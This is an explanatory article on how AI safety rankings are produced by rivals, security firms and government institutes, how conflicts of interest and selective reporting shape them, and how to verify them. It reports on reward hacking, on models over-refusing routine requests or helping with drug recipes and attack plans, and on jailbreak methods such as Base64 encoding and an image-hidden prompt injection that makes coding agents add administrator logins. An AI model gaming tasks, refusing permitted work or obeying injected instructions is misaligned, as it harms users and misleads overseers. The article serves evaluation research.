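# Safety test results published by AI developers' rivals and small evaluators, and how to verify them independently

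## What these results are and who publishes them

AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a company's network, and most add further protections around the model. Rival developers, security firms, nonprofits and government institutes test how well these protections work and publish the results, often as a ranking of models. Many of these publishers have something to gain from the outcome, and few release enough material for others to repeat the test.

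In a typical ranking, invented here as an example, a small security firm writes 50 harmful requests, rewords each one to get it past a model's protections, and sends each reworded request once to Model A and once to Model B. The firm reports that 6 of the 50 attacks succeeded on Model A and 12 on Model B, and it calls A twice as safe.

### The terms behind the numbers

A model is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Customers usually use a model as part of a deployed system, which adds standing instructions, settings for how randomly the model picks its words, filters and monitoring. A safeguard is any measure, in the model or around it, that stops the model from giving harmful help. Examples include training the model to refuse harmful requests and running a separate program that checks each answer and blocks dangerous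 ones.

A test result may describe a model alone or the whole system that the public uses. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the safeguards that Z.ai had trained into it, as a business hosting the model for itself would. It tested the safeguards of the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, as the public gets them. CAISI cautions that tests of Z.ai's own online service might produce different results.

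A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. In a crude jailbreak, an attacker may add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure", or write the request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Red teaming is the wider practice of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. For a long time it mostly produced descriptions of weaknesses. Testers now increasingly use it to produce scores, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a critique by Microsoft researchers of how the field compares those scores.

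The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the tester judges to have been achieved within a stated number of tries. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, testers normally count goals, meaning the original harmful requests, and may try hundreds of attacks for each one. The name is therefore a little misleading, since it suggests a share of attacks. The invented firm tries one attack per goal, so for its ranking the two counts agree, at 12% for Model A and 24% for Model B. A judge decides whether each answer counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple program that searches for certain phrases, or another AI model.

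### How a ranking comes about

1. The tester chooses harmful requests. They stand in for everything a real attacker might want, so the choice fixes what the ranking is about. CAISI used 30 requests for help with offensive hacking and gave each an openly malicious purpose, because a good deal of hacking work also has legitimate uses.

2. The tester chooses attacks. These may come from public forums, from an automated search or from a skilled person improvising. For its hacking requests CAISI took 30 public jailbreaks and reported, for each model, the one that worked best against that model.

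3. The tester sends the attacks to the system. Here somebody settles which version to test, with which safeguards and settings, and how many tries each request gets.

4. The judge scores the answers. CAISI had AI graders mark whether each answer complied fully, and it separately measured how many relevant keywords the answer contained. The second measure earned its place: on the hacking requests, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker could get a compliant answer of little use.

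5. The tester combines the scores. With one try per request this is a division. With many tries, the tester must also decide whether a single success is enough, and a rule that says yes will generally give a higher rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement, that one rate was higher than another in a particular set of trials, from an evaluative claim, that one system is safer. The invented firm also moves from the first to the second when it uses its counts of 6 and 12 to call Model A "twice as safe". That claim extends to requests, attacks and attackers that the firm never tried.

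### Who publishes

The most common publisher is the developer itself. Frontier developers, which make the most capable models, usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's properties and risks. Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, for example. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, says that developers have better access to the relevant material and more mature internal methods than outsiders do. It adds that a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. Developers also choose what to report. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 with results on coding tests, but CAISI found that Z.ai had reported none on safeguards.

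A developer may also test a rival's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, when each published its findings on the other.

Many of the publishers are security firms, and many of these firms sell tools for the problem they measure. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank models by how well they resist common jailbreaks and how well they hold up as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks on their own. F5 produces the scores with its own red-teaming product and publishes them for business customers. Gray Swan, a security startup, opened a public tracker of agent failures in December 2026.

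FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The remaining publishers are government institutes. The US has CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain has the AI Security Institute. The two sometimes work together, and NIST has published their joint evaluation of Kimi K3. In their tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

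### Third-party, independent, verified

Readers easily confuse three properties of a result: whether it comes from a third party, meaning someone other than the model's developer; whether its publisher is independent of everyone with an interest in the outcome; and whether someone else has verified it. A developer always has an interest in how its own model scores, so only a third party can be independent. But a third party may have its own interests, and even an independent publisher's result may be unverified.

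When a company tests a rival's model, the test is third-party work, but the company plainly has an interest in the result. Outside evaluators can also have less visible ties to a developer, through money or cooperation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in to them, or commissions and pays for them. They work for evaluation organisations, so they too have a stake in how this market develops. Even a single developer can work with outsiders who have quite different degrees of distance from it. At a 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI listed outside red teamers whom the company recruits, specialist bodies such as government safety institutes, and research that the company supports, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening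 AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

In a red-teaming competition in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, Gray Swan organised the event, the British institute hosted it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets, supported it. Their support doesn't make the results wrong, but "third-party" is an incomplete description of them.

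It also matters whom an evaluator is independent of. CAISI sells no product that competes with a developer's, but it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 under a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the findings show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader may consider CAISI independent of DeepSeek's American competitors and still want to know how independent it is of American trade policy.

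Outsiders can verify results from any publisher, including the one with the most at stake. Before testing GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai, the model's developer, had reported on a science test and a mathematics test. CAISI did this mainly to check that its own copy of the model was running properly, but it also confirmed Z.ai's scores. By contrast, a nonprofit that takes no money from any developer may publish a ranking that nobody else has checked.

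### Three kinds of check

"Verified" can itself refer to quite different work. Suppose that someone wants to check the ranking of Models A and B.

The easiest check is to recompute the result from the same data. The firm hands over its record of 100 outcomes, and the checker counts the successes again. If the record includes the models' full answers, a second judge can rescore them, which may change the 6 or the 12. Recomputing catches arithmetic errors and doubtful scoring, but it can't show what different requests would have produced. Often the record lacks enough detail even for a recount under different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to re-examine an earlier jailbreaking study, found that reanalysing logged data was not enough, and ran new experiments.

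Those experiments are an example of repeating a test from scratch. The group used the same 100 harmful requests as the original study and two versions of Llama 2, an older model. Meta had released its weights, so the group could obtain the same models that the first team had attacked. They found that the high success rates had depended on allowing many tries per request, and not only on the altered settings that the first team had credited. Repeat tests of a commercial system are harder to interpret because the developer may have changed the safeguards in the meantime, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. A second firm that attacked Models A and B in the same way might honestly get 8 and 11.

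The remaining check is to audit the evidence behind the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The paper is about audits of developers, but the same method can be applied to the publisher of a ranking. An auditor could read the firm's contracts, complete logs and secret list of attacks under a confidentiality agreement, and might discover that the firm ran three batches of 50 requests and published the one with the widest gap. The auditor could find this without sending any attacks, and neither recounting the published batch nor honestly repeating the test would reveal it. The auditor would still need a standard to judge whether the 50 requests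 were a sensible choice.

### Why people use the rankings

A business choosing a model can rarely run such tests itself, because it would need specialists, a stock of working attacks and a willingness to handle dangerous material. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible outside assessments let many buyers share one piece of work, which lowers the cost of checking a supplier. Without such assessments, they write, a careful developer pays for its safeguards, a careless one makes similar claims more cheaply, and the customer can't tell the two apart. Insurers have the same difficulty, and some exclude harms from AI altogether. The need for outside assessments is greatest for a company that downloads a model and hosts it, since it may get no safeguards beyond those in the weights. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, made this point about his own firm's tracker in iAfrica's *New Independent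 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The trade press passes the scores on to these buyers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reported in October 2026 on a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety of how often models take forbidden shortcuts. It gave figures of 78% for Grok and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, and asked what businesses choosing a model should make of them. Rankings appeal to journalists because they name a winner and a loser and fit in a headline. Coverage of the DeepSeek evaluation is typical. NIST announced that DeepSeek's most secure model had responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's headline was *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The article, though not the headline, mentioned that the tests ran on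 local copies of the weights and not on the developers' online services.

Governments want outside results because they otherwise have to take developers' word for how safe AI products are. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI proposes that public bodies could require a minimum level of jailbreak resistance in the models they buy, and could use rankings to decide which models to examine more closely. Kalkar and colleagues describe how several American states have begun to write outside assessment into law. Connecticut set up a pilot programme in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for official designation as independent verifiers, but does not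 require developers to hire one.

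## What the publisher stands to gain

It is worth finding out what a publisher would gain or lose from any score before reading it. This takes perhaps half an hour and needs no technical knowledge, because companies advertise much of the relevant information.

- What does the publisher sell? Its product pages usually answer this. A firm that sells tests to developers wants their goodwill, while a firm that sells protection does better when buyers think the models unsafe.
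- Who are its customers and owners? Funding announcements and acquisition notices name many of them.
- Who sits on its board, and what other posts do its founders hold? Announcements by the other organisation are often more informative than the publisher's own.
- Who chose which results to publish? This is the hardest to find out. The most useful clue is a count of all the tests that the publisher ran, including those it left out.

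Knowing what a publisher stands to gain helps the reader judge which way an error would probably lean and how much evidence to ask for, but it doesn't prove that a number is wrong.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Most press coverage was about two of them. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task without really doing it. The other measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent obeys them.

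According to its *Latest News* page, Gray Swan sells Shade, which attacks models automatically; Cygnal, which monitors and protects a system while it runs; and the Arena, a network of human red teamers. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance, along with 20 large businesses, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Investors recently put in $40 million at a $200 million valuation, and the firm plans to use the money to sell to more companies that need to protect their own AI products.

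Developers who buy Gray Swan's evaluations would like low failure rates, but businesses are more likely to buy Cygnal if failure rates are high. A reader therefore can't assume that Gray Swan gains from making models in general look either safe or dangerous.

Gray Swan's interests are easier to trace for particular groups of models. The tracker's results show that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers the builders of open-weight models safety training that is harder for later users to remove. The developers near the bottom of its prompt-injection ranking are therefore natural buyers of one of its services. The ranking could still be accurate, since a firm may build a product because it has seen the need for it.

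Zico Kolter, the co-founder and chief scientist, has a second position that matters more for OpenAI's scores. He has chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, still referred to him as chair in September 2026. The committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI and can halt the release of a model. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he could attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions.

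A low failure rate for an OpenAI model therefore reflects well on a committee that Gray Swan's chief scientist chairs. But the post also gives him a duty to be hard on OpenAI, and some evidence suggests he has been. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of how OpenAI has kept its restructuring promises, cites his court testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. The review also expresses doubt that a committee of part-time board members, with no publicly known dedicated staff, can supervise the company properly.

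Neither side has hidden the connection. OpenAI listed Kolter's role at Gray Swan when it announced his appointment to its board in 2024. But the tracker's launch announcement doesn't mention Kolter or his OpenAI post, and iAfrica, which quotes him on the results, identifies him only as Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist.

### What the firm says about its independence

In the launch announcement, Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over the findings and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It contrasts these with the private evaluations it does for developers. This implies that a private Gray Swan result cited in a developer's system card comes with a weaker guarantee than a result on the tracker.

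Because the firm funds its public tests itself, no developer can withhold payment for a test over a bad score. The firm's income still comes from its customers, several of whom it ranks.

The announcement doesn't set out the terms of the conflict policy. To deal with the interests described here, the policy would have to specify whether Kolter takes any part in choosing, scoring or announcing tests of OpenAI's models, whether customers see their scores before publication and can dispute them, and whether the staff who sell evaluations have any say in the tracker. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, has published some of its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo Research also argues there that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, so a firm can hold such a policy and still take developers' money.

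A publisher's interests can also change with the market. In July 2024 California was considering SB-1047, a bill that would have required audits of AI developers. Dan Hendrycks, a Gray Swan adviser, had links to the bill. Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet its auditing requirements. Hendrycks chose to divest from the firm. On its sales page, Gray Swan now offers developers in regulated fields third-party evaluation with documentation "that satisfies regulators and auditors". This doesn't break the 2024 promise, which was about one bill, but the firm now has an interest in rules that call for outside testing.

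### The results beside the interests

The table lists the scores reported in the press beside each developer's known connection with Gray Swan. Lower is better in both score columns. The prompt-injection figure is how often attackers compromised the model within 15 attacks. A dash means the coverage included no figure.

| Developer | Connection with Gray Swan | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
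|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer; Kolter chairs its safety committee | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), the best | – |
| Anthropic | Customer | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | Close behind Google |
| Google | Customer | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon), the best |
| xAI | Customer | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |
| Nvidia | Partner on 12 of the benchmarks | Among the worst | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL), the worst |
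| Moonshot | None announced | Among the worst | 64.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Most of these figures come from iAfrica, but Moonshot's prompt-injection score comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's models took the first four places on reward hacking.

The scores rule out the possibility that Gray Swan simply rewards its customers. Customers hold the best places on reward hacking, but xAI and Google are also customers, and their models cheated in more than half of the runs. The scores are less informative about whether Gray Swan favours OpenAI in particular, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. If Gray Swan doesn't favour OpenAI, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are equally likely to come first on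 any benchmark. If it does, OpenAI comes first 90% of the time and the other two 5% each.

OpenAI's win on reward hacking is then 2.7 times as likely if the publisher favours OpenAI as it is if the publisher is fair, which raises the probability of favouritism from 10% to 23%. Google's win on prompt injection is much less likely under favouritism, which lowers the probability to about 4%. But this second step works only if a biased publisher would tilt every benchmark. If it tilted only reward hacking, Google's win would be no evidence against favouritism, and the probability would stay at 23%. Someone without the publisher's connections would have to measure reward hacking again to distinguish these cases, because the scores alone aren't enough.

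Grok also did far worse than Claude in the Center for AI Safety's test of forbidden shortcuts, which offers a little support. However, the center's reported figures did not cover OpenAI's models, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, used to advise Gray Swan.

Few firms enjoy embarrassing a partner, so Nvidia's last place is some evidence of honesty, but it is weaker than it may seem because Nvidia had no announced part in building the prompt injection test. The 12 benchmarks that Gray Swan developed with Nvidia cover topics such as data protection and bias, and Gray Swan lists prompt injection separately. The Nvidia model's scores on those 12 would be better evidence. Nvidia also has more than one interest at stake. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* describes a platform Nvidia has launched that restrains AI agents from outside the model. Customers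 have more use for such a platform if attackers can easily hijack the models.

Several developers helped with the research behind the prompt-injection benchmark. Gray Swan says the benchmark draws on its work with frontier labs. Earlier in 2026, it reported on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. It designed the competition with the American and British government institutes and with labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The resulting paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has nine authors from Gray Swan and 17 from those three developers, but none from Google. Google's models now lead the tracker's prompt-injection ranking, so any advantage the other developers gained by helping with the research was not enough to put them first.

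### Firms that sell the remedy

Security firms more often have a simpler interest than Gray Swan's. They find a weakness in well-known models, announce it, and sell protection against it.

In July 2026, the Israeli security company DeepKeep announced an attack it calls InkJect (DeepKeep, 2026). The attacker hides instructions in an image, for example as white text on a white background, and places the image in a public code repository. When a developer asks an AI model to build something with reference to that repository, the model retrieves the image, reads the hidden text and follows it. In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and the model also built a member login with administrator credentials, which would let an attacker in. DeepKeep reports that two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models were susceptible.

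DeepKeep's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt some of its claims than others. Anyone with the image and access to the model could check whether the attack works, so DeepKeep would be foolish to invent that result. The announcement also claims that existing security has "no way to detect" the attack, but tests on a few models and some text scanners can hardly establish that for every product on the market. Finally, DeepKeep's chief technology officer concludes that businesses need "purpose-built security", which DeepKeep sells. That may be sound advice, but supporting it would take a different experiment, comparing attacked systems with and without such a product, and with cheaper remedies such as not letting the model create accounts. Cisco, which also sells AI security, similarly concluded from its own tests that protection must move outside the model, according to SC Media's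 *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

Published results can also make models look less safe than they are, even when every result is accurate, because a firm whose attack fails has little to announce. If 20 firms each try a new attack and two succeed, the public reads two press releases about broken models and none about the 18 failures.

### Evaluators that developers own

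A developer can also own the evaluator, or part of it. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software lets businesses attack their own AI applications to look for weaknesses. The project's page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 had used the software by the time of the announcement.

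Many users of Promptfoo's testing software compare models with it, so a slant in it would affect many tests that look unrelated. Nothing suggests that there is one. Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting many providers' models, and the code remains open source under a licence that lets anyone read it, copy it and maintain a separate version. An obviously unfair scoring rule would therefore be hard to hide. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing neglect, such as a delay in adding a new attack or supporting a rival's latest model, and OpenAI now employs the people who set those priorities.

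Scale AI prepares training data for many developers and also publishes benchmarks, some of them about safety. In June 2025 Meta paid around $15 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Meta can't direct Scale through its shares, but it owns nearly half of the company's value and is also a large customer.

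Scale answered its critics within days. Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Scale remained independent and would give Meta no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Wang would stay on Scale's board but take no part in daily management, and directors would step aside from matters in which they had a conflict. These commitments are more specific than anything in Gray Swan's launch announcement. They address customers' worry about their data, but they don't mention Scale's benchmarks or how Scale would handle a result that embarrassed Meta.

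Scale has continued to evaluate models since then. Scale Labs' *Papers* page lists PropensityBench, a safety benchmark from November 2025 with co-authors from universities and Google DeepMind. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company and a Singapore government agency tested 19 models on questions of Singaporean law. Co-authors from a rival developer or a government offer modest protection, because they would probably object to an openly slanted test, but they may have no say over which other results Scale publishes.

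Axios also warned that rival developers might hesitate to share data with a company so close to Meta. Rivals could then withhold early access or technical help, leaving their models missing from a ranking or badly configured for it. Some rivals seem to have kept working with Scale, though. When it cut dozens of jobs in December 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Google among the labs whose models the affected team helped to improve.

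### Choosing which results to publish

A publisher can mislead by running many tests and reporting only the ones it likes, even if it alters no scores. The resulting bias is easy to calculate.

Suppose that Models A and B are equally safe, and that the publisher would like A to win. It runs a test and calls A's lead "significant" if chance alone would produce a lead that large only 5% of the time. On one test, then, A has a 5% chance of a false win and a 95% chance of none. If the publisher runs ten independent tests, the chance that none of them gives A a false win is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 60%. The chance of at least one false win is

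1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

So a publisher that runs ten tests has a 40% chance of being able to announce truthfully that A beat B by a significant margin on at least one test. With 17 tests, the number of benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker, the chance would be 58%. A publisher that only wants a headline, whichever model wins, has about a 65% chance of getting one from ten tests.

Real tests are seldom independent. If all ten use similar requests and the same judge, then if A gets lucky on one, it will tend to get lucky on the others, and the chance of at least one false win falls below 40%. If all ten were copies of one test, the chance would fall back to 5%.

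The publisher can fix this by reporting every test it ran. One significant win out of ten could easily be luck, as the calculation shows. Three or more would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, and would be good evidence that A is safer on whatever the tests measure. A reader who sees one win but doesn't know how many tests the publisher ran can't tell which case applies.

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a capability ranking in which visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of large developers could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They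 also entered two identical copies of one model and got different scores, so a developer could improve its best score just by entering more often.

How much the publisher could gain depends on how noisy the scores are. For example, if all 27 versions were equally good and each score typically missed the true value by 10 points (an assumed standard error), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

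LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer was free to submit more versions. It also objected to a simulation in the paper that treated the versions as equally good. Versions do differ, so a developer that picks the highest scorer is partly picking a better model. The objection is fair as to the size of the estimated effect, but it doesn't eliminate the effect. The version with the highest of many noisy scores is usually both better and luckier than average, and the luck would disappear if LMArena scored that version again on fresh votes. The critics also had an interest, since many of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on the leaderboard, but anyone who can do the calculation can check their argument about luck.

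Safety results offer similar openings. Gray Swan tells prospective customers that its private findings are rigorous enough to cite in a model card, and Forbes counted 11 system cards that mention the firm. The developer decides what goes into these cards, and there may have been several rounds of testing before the one it cites, often for the good reason that it fixed weaknesses in between. Correcting a benchmark can also help the developer. According to *Gray Swan*, a web page that summarises the firm's part in testing Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic together found and corrected grading mistakes in a benchmark on which that model then scored best. Grading mistakes are common and should be corrected, but a developer has more reason to look for those that hurt its own model. Even honest corrections can therefore favour the developer that took part, unless someone looks equally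 hard on behalf of its rivals.

Publicity can be selective even when the underlying data are not. Gray Swan put the tracker's results online under terms that let others examine and cite them. Its launch announcement, however, gives scores for only one of the 17 benchmarks, reward hacking, and names only the models that did best, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. It leaves out Google's lead on prompt injection. It also leaves out Nvidia's last place, though it quotes an Nvidia manager praising the project. The announcement therefore gives a more flattering picture of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia than the tracker does.

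### Why an interested publisher may still be right

Concern for reputation discourages bias, at least where someone can detect it. Developers pay Gray Swan partly for results that other people will believe, and those results would lose their value if the firm became known for favouring a customer. Its six best-known customers compete with one another, so if it scored one too generously, the other five would have a motive to complain and enough skilled staff to examine their own models' scores. None of them has a reason to object if a test is too easy on all of them, so their scrutiny protects the order of a ranking better than the accuracy of the failure rates.

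Publishing a ranking may also push developers to compete on safety, and Kolter says he hopes for a "race to the top". Google's results show signs of improvement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one very strong attempt and in 63% with a hundred, while their success rates against rival models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached up to 92%. Google's newer models now have the lowest rates on the tracker. The two benchmarks allowed attackers different numbers of attempts, so the figures don't measure how much Google improved, and Google may have had other reasons to work on the problem. Still, a publisher that wanted to protect its earlier winner would not have reported the change.

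Most of the people who know best how to break AI models earn their living from it, so a reader who dismissed everyone with a financial interest would have few results left. Kolter and Matt Fredrikson founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security, in 2023. That year, they helped discover that adding a string of seemingly random characters to a request could get past a model's safeguards. The discovery was excellent advertising for the company, but anyone could confirm it by pasting in the characters.

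## When a developer tests a rival's model

A developer that tests a rival's model has the most obvious interest in a bad score, but it is also one of the few publishers of test results with the staff and tools to test the model well. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models by agreement, and both published long accounts of their work, including their mistakes. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the figures are out of date, but the accounts still show how a test by a rival can go wrong.

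### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can work either way. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

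Both companies tested the models through the interface that outside programmers use rather than through ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and filters. Each also relaxed some of the filters on that interface so they wouldn't interrupt the other's tests. The results therefore describe models with some of their safeguards removed, and neither company presents them as a measure of how safe its rival's products were.

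Anthropic relied mainly on an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help without refusing. The agent invented situations and played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. It looked for faults in the tested model, such as helping with crimes, flattering the user and trying to preserve itself. Claude Opus 4 then scored the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's jailbreak test was more conventional. OpenAI asked each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or surrounding it with distracting instructions. An automatic grader scored the answers, and OpenAI reported how each model did on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. It also tested whether models would keep a password secret and whether they made up facts. To see whether they cheated or lied, it ran 13 simulated work situations 100 times each.

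Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. When given standing instructions that encouraged compliance, they helped with drug recipes and plans to attack sporting events, usually after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 helped with many of the same requests, but less fully and after more elaborate excuses. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Bowman and colleagues attach little meaning to the absolute scores because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions.

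On OpenAI's jailbreak test, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than both Claude models. OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures and concluded that grader errors caused most of this lead. The grader correctly scored blunt refusals, but it often counted an answer as a failure if the model declined the harmful part and offered something legitimate. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader counted this as a successful attack. Claude answered this way more often than OpenAI's models, so the errors lowered its score more.

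Some real differences remained. Both Claude models were weakest when an attacker rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past, such as which tactics for promoting racism used to work best. o3 resisted this better and failed mostly on encoded text. In a few cases Claude resisted an attack in a less common language, such as Guarani, apparently because it hadn't understood the request. This gets the same score as a principled refusal, but the protection would disappear once the model learned the language.

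### Two meanings of refusal

The two papers can appear to contradict each other about refusals. OpenAI reports that Claude refused as much as 70% of the time in its tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less. Bowman and colleagues report that o3 refused unnecessarily more often than any other model they tested, in about 4% of its conversations, compared with less than 1% of Sonnet 4's.

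OpenAI and Anthropic counted different kinds of refusals. OpenAI asked for obscure facts with web search switched off, so a refusal usually meant a reply of "I don't know." On one set of short questions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each declined a third of the history questions, while Opus 4 declined 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Anthropic counted refusals of low-risk requests. In one of its test conversations, o3 repeatedly declined routine security work such as reviewing a document.

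A 70% refusal rate also doesn't show by itself that Claude did worse. On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but o3 attempted more. As an invented example, suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions, another answers 30, and each gets half of its answers right. The first gives 45 right and 45 wrong answers, and the second gives 15 of each. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. Someone who can easily check the answers would prefer the first model, but the second would probably suit someone who can't.

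### How the tester's own models shape a test

Both companies described features of their tests that made the comparison unequal. The table shows which side each feature probably helped.

| What the tester did | Tester | Models it probably helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ran most tests in software built for Claude | Anthropic | Claude |
| Used Claude to play the user and score the results | Anthropic | Unclear |
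| Replayed conversations that had broken OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Claude |
| Left out a type of instruction that Claude doesn't support | OpenAI | Claude |
| Used a grader that misread polite redirections | OpenAI | OpenAI's |

Several of OpenAI's choices helped its rival, because developers often build safety tests by looking for weaknesses in their own models. For one test, OpenAI's red teamers had talked to particular models until they found conversations that led those models to break their instructions. OpenAI then replayed the same conversations to Claude, word for word. Both Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI says one would expect, since nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses.

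A test built from attacks that broke a developer's own model can make that model look much less safe than an equally safe rival. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 attacks on its own model and a rival's, 100 succeed against each, and the two models' weaknesses are unrelated. If the developer builds its test from the 100 attacks that broke its own model, that model will fail all 100 and the rival's will fail about 10.

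The developer then trains its model against those 100 attacks until only five of them still work. Its model now fails five times, while the rival's fails ten times. If the training doesn't generalise beyond those attacks, the developer's model is no safer against new ones than it was before. The same test can therefore favour either company, depending on whether the developer has already trained its model against the attacks. Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias in either direction is smaller than in this example.

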